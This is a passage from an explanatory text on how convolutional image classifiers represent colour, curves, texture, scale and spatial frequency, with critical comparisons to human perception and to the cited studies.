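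It is uncertain how much of this applies to InceptionV1, which has 64 units in each of its first two layers and so no tight bottleneck. When Harris and colleagues trained their networks on ImageNet, the pattern appeared only in part, and accuracy was between 5% and 20%. Networks that small may provide little evidence about a working ImageNet classifier. Opponent units were much more common in networks trained on six classes of scene photographs, where accuracy reached 80%, but the later layers still didn't show the organisation seen with CIFAR-10.

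### Comparisons with human colour vision

Human vision has more than one opponent system, which complicates comparisons with opponent units in CNNs. Early visual cells compare the outputs of the eye's three kinds of cone, while colour appearance seems to follow red against green and blue against yellow. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) notes that these two sets of axes do not line up. A "blue–yellow unit" in a CNN could therefore resemble one human system without resembling the other, and Harris and colleagues did not expect their networks' axes to match either human system.

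People also divide the continuous range of hues into categories such as green and blue. To test whether a CNN does the same, de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (*Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, 2022) trained new output layers on top of one that had learned to recognise objects. The network's colour boundaries resembled those that people report, though its training had included no colour names.

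In *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, Akbarinia (2025) measured how closely networks' colour categories match human ones. He trained a simple classifier on a network's features to find the odd one out among four images of coloured shapes. He then showed it two images in a test colour and one in a typical example of each of two categories, such as green and blue, so there was no correct answer. If the classifier picked green as the odd one out, the test colour counted as closer to blue. He repeated this for all pairs of eight categories to assign each test colour a category. Networks trained only on images, including an ImageNet ResNet-50, agreed with about 80% of the human data.

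Akbarinia also compared 24 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks, and found that the task made a large difference. Human-like categories appeared mainly in networks trained to recognise objects or scenes or to divide an image into meaningful regions, and were absent from those trained on low-level tasks such as removing noise.

Finer comparisons have found less agreement between networks and humans. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues, 2023) compared people's judgements of colour similarity, collected in an online survey, with similarities computed from the features of CNNs and vision transformers, and found striking differences. This result and Akbarinia's can both be right, because eight broad categories need less precision than degrees of similarity. Akbarinia's added classifier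 could also pick out whatever colour information helped with its task, whereas a similarity computed directly from a network's features depends on everything those features contain.

*Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) compares networks with people on the smallest colour differences people can detect. Around each reference colour, the researchers sampled 250 colours that people cannot tell apart from it and 250 that they can. They then took the 250 colours that a network represented as most similar to the reference, and divided the overlap between this set and the colours people cannot tell apart from it by the union of the two sets. The best of about 50 networks scored roughly 0.22, which the researchers describe as weak agreement. But choosing 250 colours at random from the 500 would give an overlap of about 125 and a union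 of about 375, for a score of 0.33. A best score below chance suggests a problem with the measurement or its description, so it is poor evidence about the networks.

*Alignment of color discrimination in humans and image segmentation networks* cites studies of colour illusions and contrast in which deeper networks did better than shallow ones at their training task but behaved less like people. The order of training also matters. In *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, a network trained on greyscale images before colour ones developed filters that depended more on brightness.

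### Curve detectors

The best-supported claim about early units is that ten units in mixed3b detect curves, each at a different angle. The Circuits researchers studied these units for months, concentrating on unit 379. They gathered five kinds of evidence, each of which guards against a different mistake.

1. **Optimised images.** Every search ended in a curve, even when the researchers added a term that rewards images for differing from one another. Many of the unit's top photographs show clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. But the search adds only what raises the activation, and it didn't add clocks. The result also makes a second, equally strong stimulus unlikely. It leaves open what happens at ordinary activations.

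2. **Photographs from the whole range.** The unit is active for about 11% of image patches. The strongest activations come from clear curves at the right angle, and weak ones from curves that are too flat or slightly turned. Before the rectifier, straight lines give values near zero, and curves turned by more than 45 degrees give the most negative ones. One of the researchers sorted over 800 patches by hand without seeing the activations, and his groups matched different activation levels. This counts against the worry that a unit does one thing at its peak and something else below it.

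3. **Tuning by angle.** As a curve turns, the activation of each unit rises and falls around a preferred angle, and where one unit fades another takes over. Ten units that merely happened to have similar visualisations would be unlikely to divide the circle among themselves like this. Two gaps remain, which other units that respond to curves at two angles help to fill.

4. **Drawn curves.** Simple drawings, with no objects or background, raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. So the unit doesn't need a wheel or a clock. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The researchers also drew angles made of two straight lines, in case any contour running in the right direction would do. These gave weaker activations, which grew as the corner became rounder.

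5. **Weights.** The researchers traced how earlier units combine into curve detectors, then wrote a short program that set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers according to their explanation. The resulting network had curve detectors too, as Olah shows. An explanation that left out an essential step should have failed here. The test doesn't prove that InceptionV1 does nothing else besides.

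The evidence from photographs is the most open to doubt. Clear and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's total activation, so the other 45% comes from patches that the researcher did not sort as curves. When the team visualised which units in the layer below were responsible for this activation, they often found faint curves that he had missed. They may well be right, but this check uses a visualisation to decide what is in a photograph, so it is less independent than the evidence from drawings.

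In the drawings, barely visible changes to the angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. So although "curve detector" is a good description of what the unit responds to, it is a poor basis for predicting the unit's exact activation.

Even for these well-understood units, some details of the visualisations need careful interpretation. Strong, opposite colours appear on the two sides of the curve, which suggests that a colour change at the edge raises the activation, yet the drawings show that the unit hardly needs one. The visualisations also contain short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The same lines appear in other networks, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. The researchers considered several explanations, such as the spokes of wheels and the marks on clock faces, but did not clearly favour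 any of them.

Curve units also occur in the neighbouring layers, in slightly different forms. In conv2d2 and mixed3a, they also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way, a secondary response that is absent by mixed3b. In mixed4a, one apparent curve detector responded at two further angles, which was unexplained until photographs showed that it was detecting the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle.

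Neurons in animals may respond to similar features. *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4* reports images optimised for single neurons in monkeys. The images contain curves, textures and eye-like patterns, and fall into groups that resemble CNN visualisations. Such studies usually optimise the images using an artificial network fitted to the neurons' responses, so some of the resemblance may come from that network.

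All five kinds of evidence concern what activates the curve units, not how far InceptionV1's labels depend on them. Testing that dependence requires changing the network and checking how its labels change. Olah describes such a test on a different unit, which responds to animal heads and necks facing right. After the team removed that unit, InceptionV1 misclassified animals that faced right.

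## How networks represent texture

A texture such as fur, gravel or woven cloth repeats a small pattern across a surface. Convolution suits this regularity because each filter runs over the whole image, so the network doesn't have to learn a separate fur detector for each part of the image.

Pooling then preserves how much of a pattern an image contains but discards much of the information about where the pattern is. If a unit's activations at four positions are 3, 0, 3, 0 for one image and 0, 0, 3, 3 for another, the average is 1.5 for both. InceptionV1 averages activations this way just before it computes class scores. Averaging loses little information about fur, which still looks like fur when its tufts are rearranged. It loses more about a face, because the eyes, nose and mouth would give the same averages in any order unless some earlier unit responds to their arrangement.

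### The Gram matrix

An average treats each channel separately, so it misses which patterns occur together. Suppose one channel responds to vertical lines and another to horizontal lines, and each is active in half of the image. If it is the same half, the image contains a grid. If the halves differ, it contains two areas of stripes, but the averages are the same as before. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, captured this difference with the *Gram matrix* of a layer. Each entry multiplies the activations of two channels at every position and adds up the products:

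$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

Here $F_{ik}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $k$. Take two channels and four positions:

$$A=(1,0,1,0)\qquad B=(0,1,1,0)\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad G=\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{bmatrix}$$

Suppose channel A has activations (1, 0, 1, 0) at four positions and channel B has (0, 1, 1, 0). The Gram matrix entry for A with itself is 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, and the entry for B with itself is also 2. The entry for A with B is 1, because both are active only at the third position. If the positions in both channels are reordered so that the fourth comes first, followed by the third, first and second, the channels become A = (0, 1, 1, 0) and B = (0, 1, 0, 1), and all the entries stay the same. If A keeps its original order and only B changes, to (1, 0, 1, 0), the entry for A with B rises to 2. The Gram matrix therefore describes texture, because it records which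 features occur together but not where in the image they do so.

The texture representation still keeps some of the image's layout, because each position in a deep layer covers a large patch of the image, and shuffling the positions leaves the arrangement inside each patch intact. Gatys and colleagues also noticed that a yellow box in the bottom left corner of a source image reappeared near that corner in the new textures. They traced this to channels that are active only along the edges of the image, probably because of the zeros the network adds around its border.

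### Making new textures

To test the description, Gatys and colleagues used it to generate textures. The search works as in feature visualisation, except that it tries to match the Gram matrices of an existing image instead of maximising an activation. For a layer $l$ with $N_l$ channels and $M_l$ positions, the mismatch between the original matrix $G^l$ and the new one $\hat G^l$ is

$$E_l=\frac{1}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(G^l_{ij}-\hat G^l_{ij}\big)^2$$

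The search lowers the sum of these mismatches over the chosen layers of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier. Matching only the lowest layer produced images little better than noise. When the search matched all the layers up to the fourth pooling step, Gatys and colleagues found most textures almost indistinguishable from the originals, although it sometimes failed to reproduce very regular structures such as brick walls. When the source was an ordinary photograph, the new image kept small regions intact but lost their overall arrangement. The intact regions were larger when the search matched deeper layers.

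The Gram matrix also contains nearly everything VGG-19 needs to classify photographs. A linear classifier given only the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer had the right class among its top five guesses for 87.7% of images, compared with 88.6% for the whole network. This shows that the position of features in the last grid hardly matters, but it doesn't establish what those features are, so VGG-19 may not be classifying by texture. By the receptive field formula, a unit in that layer can depend on a region 268 pixels wide, more than the 224 pixels of the image. If such a unit detects a global shape, shuffling the grid would move its response without removing it.

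### Does the network have to learn this?

Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2016) found that texture synthesis does not require learned filters. In *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters*, they used a single convolutional layer with random filters. Their best version had 128 filters at each of eight sizes, from 3 to 55 pixels wide. Its textures often rivalled those from VGG-19 and sometimes looked better, especially for regular patterns such as brick walls. A year earlier, Gatys and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 study, had concluded that learned filters were crucial because texture synthesis failed when they gave VGG-19 random weights. The 2016 team suspects that the earlier search stopped too soon.

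Random filters also distinguished patches of ten different textures about as well as VGG-19 did. The textures synthesised with random filters are harder to judge, because the researchers compared them by eye and they varied less from one another than VGG-19's did. Some of their quality may come from staying close to the original. Gram matrices can contain enough numbers for that, since the full VGG-19 version uses about 852,000 and a 224×224 colour image has only 150,528. Gatys and colleagues reduced the description to about 177,000 numbers with hardly any loss of quality.

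*GramStatTexNet* (DuTell, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a texture with far fewer numbers, 28,929, and needs no trained filters either. It computes a Gram matrix from hand-built Gabor filters at several scales and angles. Its textures were closer to the originals than VGG-19's on classical measures of image similarity, but further away on measures that use the features of deep networks. Even this description is redundant, since leaving out more than half of the numbers caused little visible damage.

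Even in an untrained network, applying filters at every position and averaging the products of their outputs describes texture well. In Offert and Bell's terms, CNNs' ability to represent texture easily is part of their perceptual topology in the narrow, architectural sense. This ability does not establish whether a trained classifier relies on texture.

The description matches human perception better for textures than for scenes. In *A parametric texture model based on deep convolutional features*, Funke, Wallis and colleagues (2017) found that the VGG-19 model closely matched how textures look to human observers. *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* reports on images that match an original's VGG-19 texture features region by region. People could tell these images from the originals more easily when the originals looked like scenes than when they looked like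 textures.

### Fur in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 has texture units as early as conv2d2, including some that respond to hatching or to coarse or fine patterns. Mixed3a has units that respond to fur-like textures. The Circuits researchers traced how mixed3b combines these units into *oriented fur detectors*, which respond to fur that parts the way hair does on a person's head.

The position of the weights matters here. Let $L$ and $R$ be the activations of two units in mixed3a, one for fur that leans left and one for fur that leans right. With illustrative weights, a unit for a parting might compute

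$$a=\max\big(0,\;(L-R)_{\text{left side}}+(R-L)_{\text{right side}}\big)$$

If the fur leans left on the left side and right on the right side, and each activation is 1, the output is 2. Fur that leans left everywhere gives 1 − 1 = 0, and swapping the two sides of the parting gives −2, which the rectifier changes to 0. A texture unit can therefore depend on arrangement within its receptive field, even though it can respond anywhere in the image. The researchers think this circuit is probably specific to ImageNet, which has many dogs.

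Unit 143 in the next module, mixed4a, is a fur unit, but its ordinary optimised image can easily make it look like a detector for part of an animal. The image contains two eyes and edges that curve downwards, which suggests the top of a dog's head. The unit's receptive field can be up to 171 pixels wide, so a head would fit.

*Feature Visualization* tests this reading with a *diversity term*. The search optimises several images together and rewards them for having different Gram matrices. If $g_a$ is the Gram matrix of image $a$ written out as a list, the term is

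$$C=-\sum_a\sum_{b\ne a}\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

The fraction is 1 when two matrices are proportional and falls as they become less alike. The small matrix above gives the list (2, 1, 1, 2). An image in which only channel A is active, at two positions, gives (2, 0, 0, 0). The fraction for this pair is 4/(3.16 × 2), or 0.63. Rearranging the positions in the first image would still give 1, so the search cannot raise the fraction by moving the same features around.

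With the diversity term, some of the images for unit 143 had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. The images had little in common except the texture of fur. The photographs that activate the unit broadly confirm this, and one of them shows a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. The first image correctly included fur, since dogs' heads are covered in it, but it did not show that the unit can respond to fur without a head.

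The images without eyes are better evidence than those with them, because *Feature Visualization* warns that pushing the images to differ from one another can add unrelated features such as eyes. Neither the images nor the spoon shows how much a head adds to the activation when fur is already present. Testing the unit on patches of fur without a head, and on smooth model heads without fur, would help measure this.

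### Classifying from small patches

A classifier could have many texture units and still depend mainly on the arrangement of an object's parts. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, therefore built classifiers that cannot use that arrangement. Their *BagNets* are ResNet-50 networks in which 1×1 filters replace most of the 3×3 filters. This limits the receptive field of the top layer to 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version. The network computes class scores separately for each patch of that size and averages them over the image, so larger structures affect the label only through the scores of individual patches.

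With patches 17 pixels wide, the top five predictions included the correct class for 80.5% of ImageNet images, about the same as for AlexNet, an early CNN classifier. With 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2% of the image, this rose to 87.6%. Before deep learning, methods that counted local features had reached at most 75%.

Because BagNets add up the patch scores, the patches that decide a label are easy to find. For the tench, a large fish, they often show fingers in front of a greenish background, since people hold the fish up for the camera. Text identifies book jackets, and beaks identify flamingos. Fingers, letters and beaks are local shapes, not repeating surface patterns. The accuracy of BagNets therefore shows that ImageNet classification requires little global shape, but it does not show that texture alone is enough.

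To test whether ordinary networks classify images the way a BagNet does, researchers covered several distant patches of an image, first one at a time and then together. In a BagNet, if covering one patch lowers the class score by 2 and covering another lowers it by 3, covering both lowers it by 5. A network that relied on how the two patches fit together could lose more or less than 5. VGG-16 behaved much like a BagNet when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between patches.

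Brendel and Bethge also masked the 100 small squares that were most important to a BagNet, about 13% of the image in total. When they used the 17-pixel BagNet to select the squares, the average probability of the leading class fell to 0.15 for VGG-16 but only to 0.37 for ResNet-152. Masking the squares affected all four ordinary networks in the test, but the deeper ones seem to combine these squares with information from larger areas.

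When Brendel and Bethge used the method of Gatys and colleagues to turn photographs into textures, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find such images much harder to recognise. The comparison with people favours the network, because the method matches the images to the network's own features. It may have preserved, or even added, fine patterns that VGG-16 responds to and people overlook. Brendel and Bethge could not extend the test to ResNets and DenseNets, because the method was known not to work for them. The evidence that ordinary classifiers ignore global arrangement is therefore fairly strong for VGG-16 but much weaker for the deeper networks. The test also doesn't show which cue a network would follow if shape and texture indicated different classes, as they do in cue-conflict tests.

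### Do networks group textures as people do?

The texture features that are good for recognising objects need not match the way people sort textures. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues compared the two in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026). They used 5,640 photographs with human labels from 47 classes, such as "striped", "blotchy" and "woven". They ran the photographs through 12 ImageNet classifiers, including AlexNet, Inception-v3 and several VGGs, ResNets and DenseNets, and computed Gram matrices for five layers of each. An algorithm without access to the labels then sorted the photographs into 47 clusters by how similar their Gram matrices were.

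The researchers measured the agreement between clusters and classes by their mutual information, in bits:

$$I=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the share of photographs that belong to class $x$ and cluster $y$. $I$ is 0 if the clusters are independent of the classes, and $\log_2 47$, or about 5.5 bits, if they match perfectly. The best result was about 2.7 bits, roughly what one would learn from being told which of six or seven equal groups of classes a photograph belonged to. Deeper layers usually did better than early ones.

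The study also used Brain-Score, a benchmark that scores networks on how well they predict brain activity and behaviour in object recognition. Networks with higher scores were not significantly more similar to people in how they grouped textures. The seven correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.03, and none was significant. From this, de Paolis and colleagues conclude that human texture perception involves mechanisms that CNNs trained on objects do not capture well.

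The evidence that there is no link with Brain-Score is weak. With only 12 networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 in magnitude to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The choice of layers may also have affected the scores. In the preprint, de Paolis and colleagues list five layers for Inception-v3, all from its first few convolutions, which would lower its score if deeper layers do better. The 2.7 bits are also hard to interpret without a human baseline. A photograph may be both "striped" and "woven", so even people sorting the images from scratch would probably fall short of 5.5 bits.

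In a second study, *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) collected new human judgements. They showed 51 people three greyscale textures for 200 milliseconds and asked which was the odd one out. There were four kinds of image, texture photographs and imitations made by three synthesis methods, which gave six possible pairings. People's accuracy on these pairings correlated strongly with how differently three vision transformers represented the two kinds of image in each pairing. The correlation was not significant for VGG-19, the only CNN in the comparison.

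The researchers suggest that architecture may be the main reason for this difference. But six pairings are very few, and three of them involve the same synthesis method, whose patterns of black and white squares people could easily tell from everything else. The transformers also represented these patterns as the most distinct, apart from pure noise, so this one contrast could account for most of the correlation. The transformers differed from VGG-19 in training task as well as architecture. Separating the two explanations would require comparing several CNNs and transformers trained on the same task.

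## Scale and spatial frequency

A fur unit can respond to fur anywhere in an image, but usually only if the fur appears at roughly the right size. "Scale" can mean either an object's apparent size or how fine the detail in an image is. Blurring a photograph of a zebra removes fine detail but doesn't change the animal's size. Photographing the zebra from twice as far away halves its apparent width and doubles the spatial frequency of its stripes.

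### A pattern at a new size

A convolution applies the same weights at every position, so when a pattern moves, the response moves with it. But the response can disappear when the pattern changes size. The filter (1, −1, 1, −1) gives 2 for the fine stripes 1, 0, 1, 0. If the stripes become twice as wide (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), the same filter gives 0 at every position. Detecting the wide stripes requires another filter, such as (1, 1, −1, −1), which gives 2 for 1, 1, 0, 0 but 0 for the fine stripes. A later unit can add the two rectified outputs and respond to both widths, but only if training has produced both filters.

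InceptionV1 runs filters of several sizes in parallel, but this doesn't guarantee that it detects the same feature at different scales. A 5×5 filter has its own weights, so it need not detect an enlarged version of what a 3×3 filter detects.

Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, looked for units that respond to the same feature at two sizes. Each block of a ResNet adds its input to the output of its convolutions, channel by channel. If a channel prefers small spots in the input and large spots in the convolutions' output, the sum responds to both. To test for this, Longon enlarged the feature visualisation optimised for the input channel and checked that this raised the activation of the same channel in the convolutions' output. He also required the sum's responses to the visualisations optimised for the input and for the convolutions'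 output to be within a factor of 1.5 of each other.

About 18% of the channels in each of two middle blocks passed. Some of them may not represent one feature at two sizes, since even a slight rise in activation satisfies the first condition. Longon fixed these channels at their average activation and measured accuracy on enlarged photographs. Accuracy fell more than when he fixed the same number of other channels, even after allowing for the difference in accuracy on normal-sized photographs. The effect was consistent but small, so most of the network's tolerance for size probably has other sources.

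A CNN trained without varied object sizes may have hardly any tolerance for changes in size. In *Graded convolutional networks* (2026), an ordinary CNN trained on handwritten digits of one size recognised 94.9% of them at that size but only 33% to 37% at two other sizes. In *S2P-Net* (2026), a simple CNN's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 20.8% when the objects shrank to 0.6 of their training size.

Researchers can build in more tolerance by changing how the network receives the image. One of the networks in *S2P-Net* uses log-polar sampling, which redraws the image with the logarithm of the distance from the centre along one axis. If an object grows by a factor $s$, a point at distance $r$ from the centre moves to distance $sr$, and

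$$\log(sr)=\log s+\log r$$

Every point therefore moves by the same amount, $\log s$, along that axis, so the change of size becomes a shift, which convolution handles well. This network averaged 84.1% over sizes from 0.6 to 1.4, the highest of the three models tested. The method depends on the object being centred, because an off-centre object also changes shape in the redrawn image when it grows.

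### Objects that look larger in training

ImageNet classifiers are trained on objects at many sizes, because training uses random crops of different areas. But Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* that this standard procedure makes objects appear larger in training than in testing.

Suppose a dog spans half the width of a square photograph. For testing, the usual procedure resizes the photograph to 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224, so the dog is 128 pixels wide. In training, a random crop might cover half the photograph's width and contain the whole dog. Resizing that crop to 224 pixels makes the dog 224 pixels wide. In general, if the crop's width is a fraction $\sigma$ of the photograph's, the ratio of the two sizes is

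$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}}=\sigma\cdot\frac{256}{224}$$

Crops that cover 8% to 100% of the image area have a $\sigma$ between 0.28 and 1. On average, objects in test images are about 80% as large as in training images.

Enlarging the test images should therefore help, and it did for a ResNet-50 trained on 224-pixel crops:

| Width of test image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 29.4% |
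| 128 pixels | 65.4% |
| 224 pixels | 77.0% |
| 256 pixels | 78.0% |
| 288 pixels | 78.4% |
| 320 pixels | 78.3% |
| 384 pixels | 77.7% |
| 448 pixels | 76.6% |

The best test width, 288 pixels, is close to 224/0.80 = 280. Larger test images also contain more detail, which could explain some of the gain. However, Touvron and colleagues report that for 224-pixel test images, training on 160-pixel crops works better than on 224-pixel crops. The test images contain the same detail in both cases, and the smaller training crops contain less detail, so detail can't explain that result.

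Accuracy is low at 64 pixels partly because shrinking an image makes its objects smaller and destroys fine detail. It also shrinks the network's last grid, over which each channel is averaged, from 7×7 to 2×2 positions. A channel is more likely to be inactive at all 4 positions than at all 49, and the share of averages equal to zero rose from 0.5% to 29.8%. The final layer had rarely received zeros in training. Retraining only the last layers at the new image size brings the distribution of these averages close to what it was in the original training.

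Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, compared 20 ImageNet classifiers, including CNNs and transformers, on progressively smaller images. The measure was the smallest relative size at which a classifier keeps a fixed share of its normal accuracy. More accurate classifiers tolerated smaller images, with a correlation of −0.89 between accuracy and this smallest size. The fitted line is

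$$S=1.639-1.282\,A$$

where $A$ is the normal accuracy. It predicts a smallest size of 0.74 for a classifier with 70% accuracy and 0.61 for one with 80%. Once accuracy was taken into account, the number of weights added almost nothing to the prediction.

This test changes object size and spatial detail together. An image reduced from 224 to 112 pixels can't contain more than 56 cycles of detail across its width, so a classifier may fail because the objects are too small or because the detail it uses is gone. The results for individual architectures are also hard to use, because by the paper's definition a classifier above the fitted line needs larger images than expected, but the discussion describes it as more tolerant.

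### How settings change the size of what one sees

The size of a pattern in a feature visualisation depends partly on how the researcher enlarges the image during the search. Many procedures work in stages called *octaves*. They optimise a small image, then enlarge the result and continue optimising. This makes larger pictures possible because the coarse structure of the small image carries over to the large one. In music and vision science, an octave is a doubling of frequency, but in feature visualisation the word applies to a stage with any amount of enlargement.

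Offert and Bell generated their images of InceptionV3's class outputs at three sizes, or octaves, each 1.5 times as wide as the one before. The final width of 672 pixels implies earlier widths of about 299 and 448. They ran 2,000 optimisation steps at each size.

A unit's receptive field stays the same size in pixels as the canvas grows. Suppose a unit responds best to an eye 40 pixels wide. An eye of that size takes up 13% of the width of the first canvas but only 6% of the last. The two enlargements also stretch an eye drawn on the first canvas from 40 pixels to 60 and then 90. If the stretched eye no longer activates the unit strongly, the search may alter it or add new 40-pixel eyes beside or inside it. The finished picture could then contain eyes 40, 60 and 90 pixels wide, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the unit responds to eyes of many sizes.

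Class outputs have a similar problem. On the last canvas, InceptionV3 receives an image 2.25 times as wide as its usual input, so its final average covers many more positions. Several copies of an object, or of its parts, can then contribute to the score. A picture crowded with small fence posts is therefore poor evidence that the classifier responds most strongly to small posts in photographs.

Other settings also affect the size of the patterns. The Fourier method, for example, favours broader patterns because it makes fine waves grow more slowly. To find out which size activates a unit most, researchers can cut the pattern out of a finished visualisation, feed it to the network at several sizes and record the unit's activation. Longon's enlargement test is a simple version of this.

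### Units that compare fine and coarse detail

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), an article from the Circuits project, describes fifteen units in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smoothness on the other.

The evidence resembles that for curve detectors. Optimised images show the contrast even when the optimisation includes a diversity term. The photographs that activate the units most often show a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the small head feathers of a hummingbird. In drawn images with fine waves on one side and coarse waves on the other, each unit responds most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the units cover the full circle.

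All fifteen of these units combine the same two groups of units in conv2d2, one for fine patterns and one for coarse patterns, but arrange them differently. The weights work as they do in the detector for parted fur. A unit for fine detail on the left has positive weights for the fine group and negative weights for the coarse group on the left, and the reverse on the right. The two sides therefore cancel if they are equally fine.

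The researchers checked these groups by *matrix factorisation*, which approximates a large table of weights with a few recurring patterns. They found one combination of conv2d2 units for fine detail and one for coarse. Tests with drawn waves confirmed that each combination responds mainly to frequency and hardly to angle. In InceptionV1, a narrow layer between conv2d2 and mixed3a may make the two combinations easier to find, but similar ones appear in networks without such a layer.

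The combination for fine detail also responds slightly to bright green and magenta. This may be why the fine side of the visualisations contains only those colours, even though the units respond mainly to a difference in detail. A viewer who relied on the pictures alone might mistake the units for colour-contrast units.

The next layer, mixed3b, uses these units mainly in its boundary detectors. Of the 20 mixed3b units most strongly connected to them, eight take part in boundary detection. Some units have negative weights instead, so a change in detail lowers their activation where an object should be continuous.

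However, a change in detail doesn't always mark a boundary. The mixed3a units also respond where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark. The boundary detectors rely on other signs too, which should reduce such mistakes.

The researchers had not expected to find these units, which detect a change from fine to coarse detail. Curve detectors were easier to anticipate, because neuroscientists had already found them in animals and one can easily guess how edges could combine into a curve and why a network would need one. In hindsight, detecting a change in detail is a sensible way to separate a subject from its background in photographs, where the background is often out of focus.

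Similar units exist about a third of the way through AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, and an AlexNet trained on photographs of places has some possible examples. All these networks learned from photographs, so the comparison can't show whether the units depend on lens blur. Training the same architecture on pictures that are sharp everywhere would be a good test.

### Which frequencies carry the object

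The existence of these units doesn't show which frequencies a classifier needs to recognise an object. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured which frequencies 14 people and 76 networks needed. They used *critical band masking*, which adds noise to one range of frequencies at a time. If noise in a range makes objects hard to recognise, the person or network is sensitive to that range.

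The images were greyscale ImageNet photographs at 20% of their original contrast, and the task was to sort them into 16 categories. The noise came in seven bands, each one octave (a doubling of frequency) wide, centred on values from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. For each band, the researchers found how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. They converted these thresholds into sensitivity values and fitted a bell curve:

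$$f(x)=A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}\qquad\text{bandwidth}=2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$$

Here $x$ is the number of octaves above 1.75 cycles per image, and the bandwidth is the width of the curve at half its height. For people, $\mu$ was 4.5, which puts the centre at 1.75 × 2^4.5, or about 40 cycles per image. The bandwidth was 1.00 octave, from 28 to 56 cycles per image. In an image 224 pixels wide, one cycle at these frequencies is 4 to 8 pixels wide.

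The networks' bandwidths ranged from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. A one-octave band spans a factor of 2 in frequency, and a four-octave band spans a factor of 16. Noise that is too coarse or too fine to affect people can therefore still disrupt a network.

The estimate of 1.00 octave for people looks too precise. The fitted curve is well above zero at only two of the seven noise bands, and its shape between them comes from the choice of a bell curve. Fits to individual people averaged 1.43 octaves. The upper end of the network range is also doubtful, because it comes from a ResNet-50 that an appendix lists among the networks whose accuracy was too low to test. But even the lowest network value is well above 1.43, so the finding that networks have wider bands than people seems sound.

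Sensitivity to noise in a frequency band also doesn't necessarily show that a network uses the information in that band. Fine noise could disrupt a network by activating texture units, even if the network didn't need fine detail to recognise the object. Removing frequencies from the image would test more directly whether the network needs them. Subramanian and colleagues note that adding noise and removing frequencies give different results in people.

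Networks with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias, meaning they more often classified images by their shape when shape and texture indicated different classes. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias, and adding the centre of the band and the peak sensitivity raised this to 51%. The networks also differed in architecture and training, so the correlation doesn't show that narrowing the band would make a network rely more on shape.

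Among networks without adversarial training, those with narrower bands were more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause mistakes. Adversarially trained networks showed the opposite relationship, although it was not significant under a weaker and more commonly used attack. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggested that narrowing a network's band to match the human one might make it more robust.

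Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, began with CNNs trained to recognise objects while also matching activity in parts of the human visual system. They estimated which frequencies each network depends on by computing the change to an image that would disrupt the network most and measuring how much of that change lay in each frequency band. Networks with a larger share of the change in the human band (28 to 56 cycles per image) were more robust (rank correlation 0.98).

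They then trained new networks to depend more on that band. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phases of all other frequencies, so that only the human band still showed the object properly. The networks came to depend more on the band but became less robust, and the loss was greater when 50% of the images were altered. Favouring frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image improved robustness slightly at best, and favouring both ranges together reduced it.

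The correlation of 0.98 therefore did not establish causation. Shao and colleagues think the shift in frequencies is a by-product of learning more human-like representations. Their experiment doesn't fully settle the earlier suggestion, since a network can depend more on the human band without becoming less sensitive to noise outside it. But it makes it much less likely that a remedy based on frequency alone would work.

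Averages over many classes can also hide differences between them. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a classifier to recognise a particular class. Their method keeps random parts of an image's spectrum, checks how well the classifier recognises the class, and repeats the search within the best sets using smaller and smaller parts. The final sets contain about 5% of all frequencies.

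Five percent of an image's frequencies was not enough to recognise most ImageNet classes. The most extreme exception was "window screen". A ResNet18 recognised 66% of the complete photographs of this class but 94% of the filtered ones, so the discarded frequencies had mostly hindered recognition. That is plausible for a screen, whose regular mesh concentrates its energy in a few frequencies.

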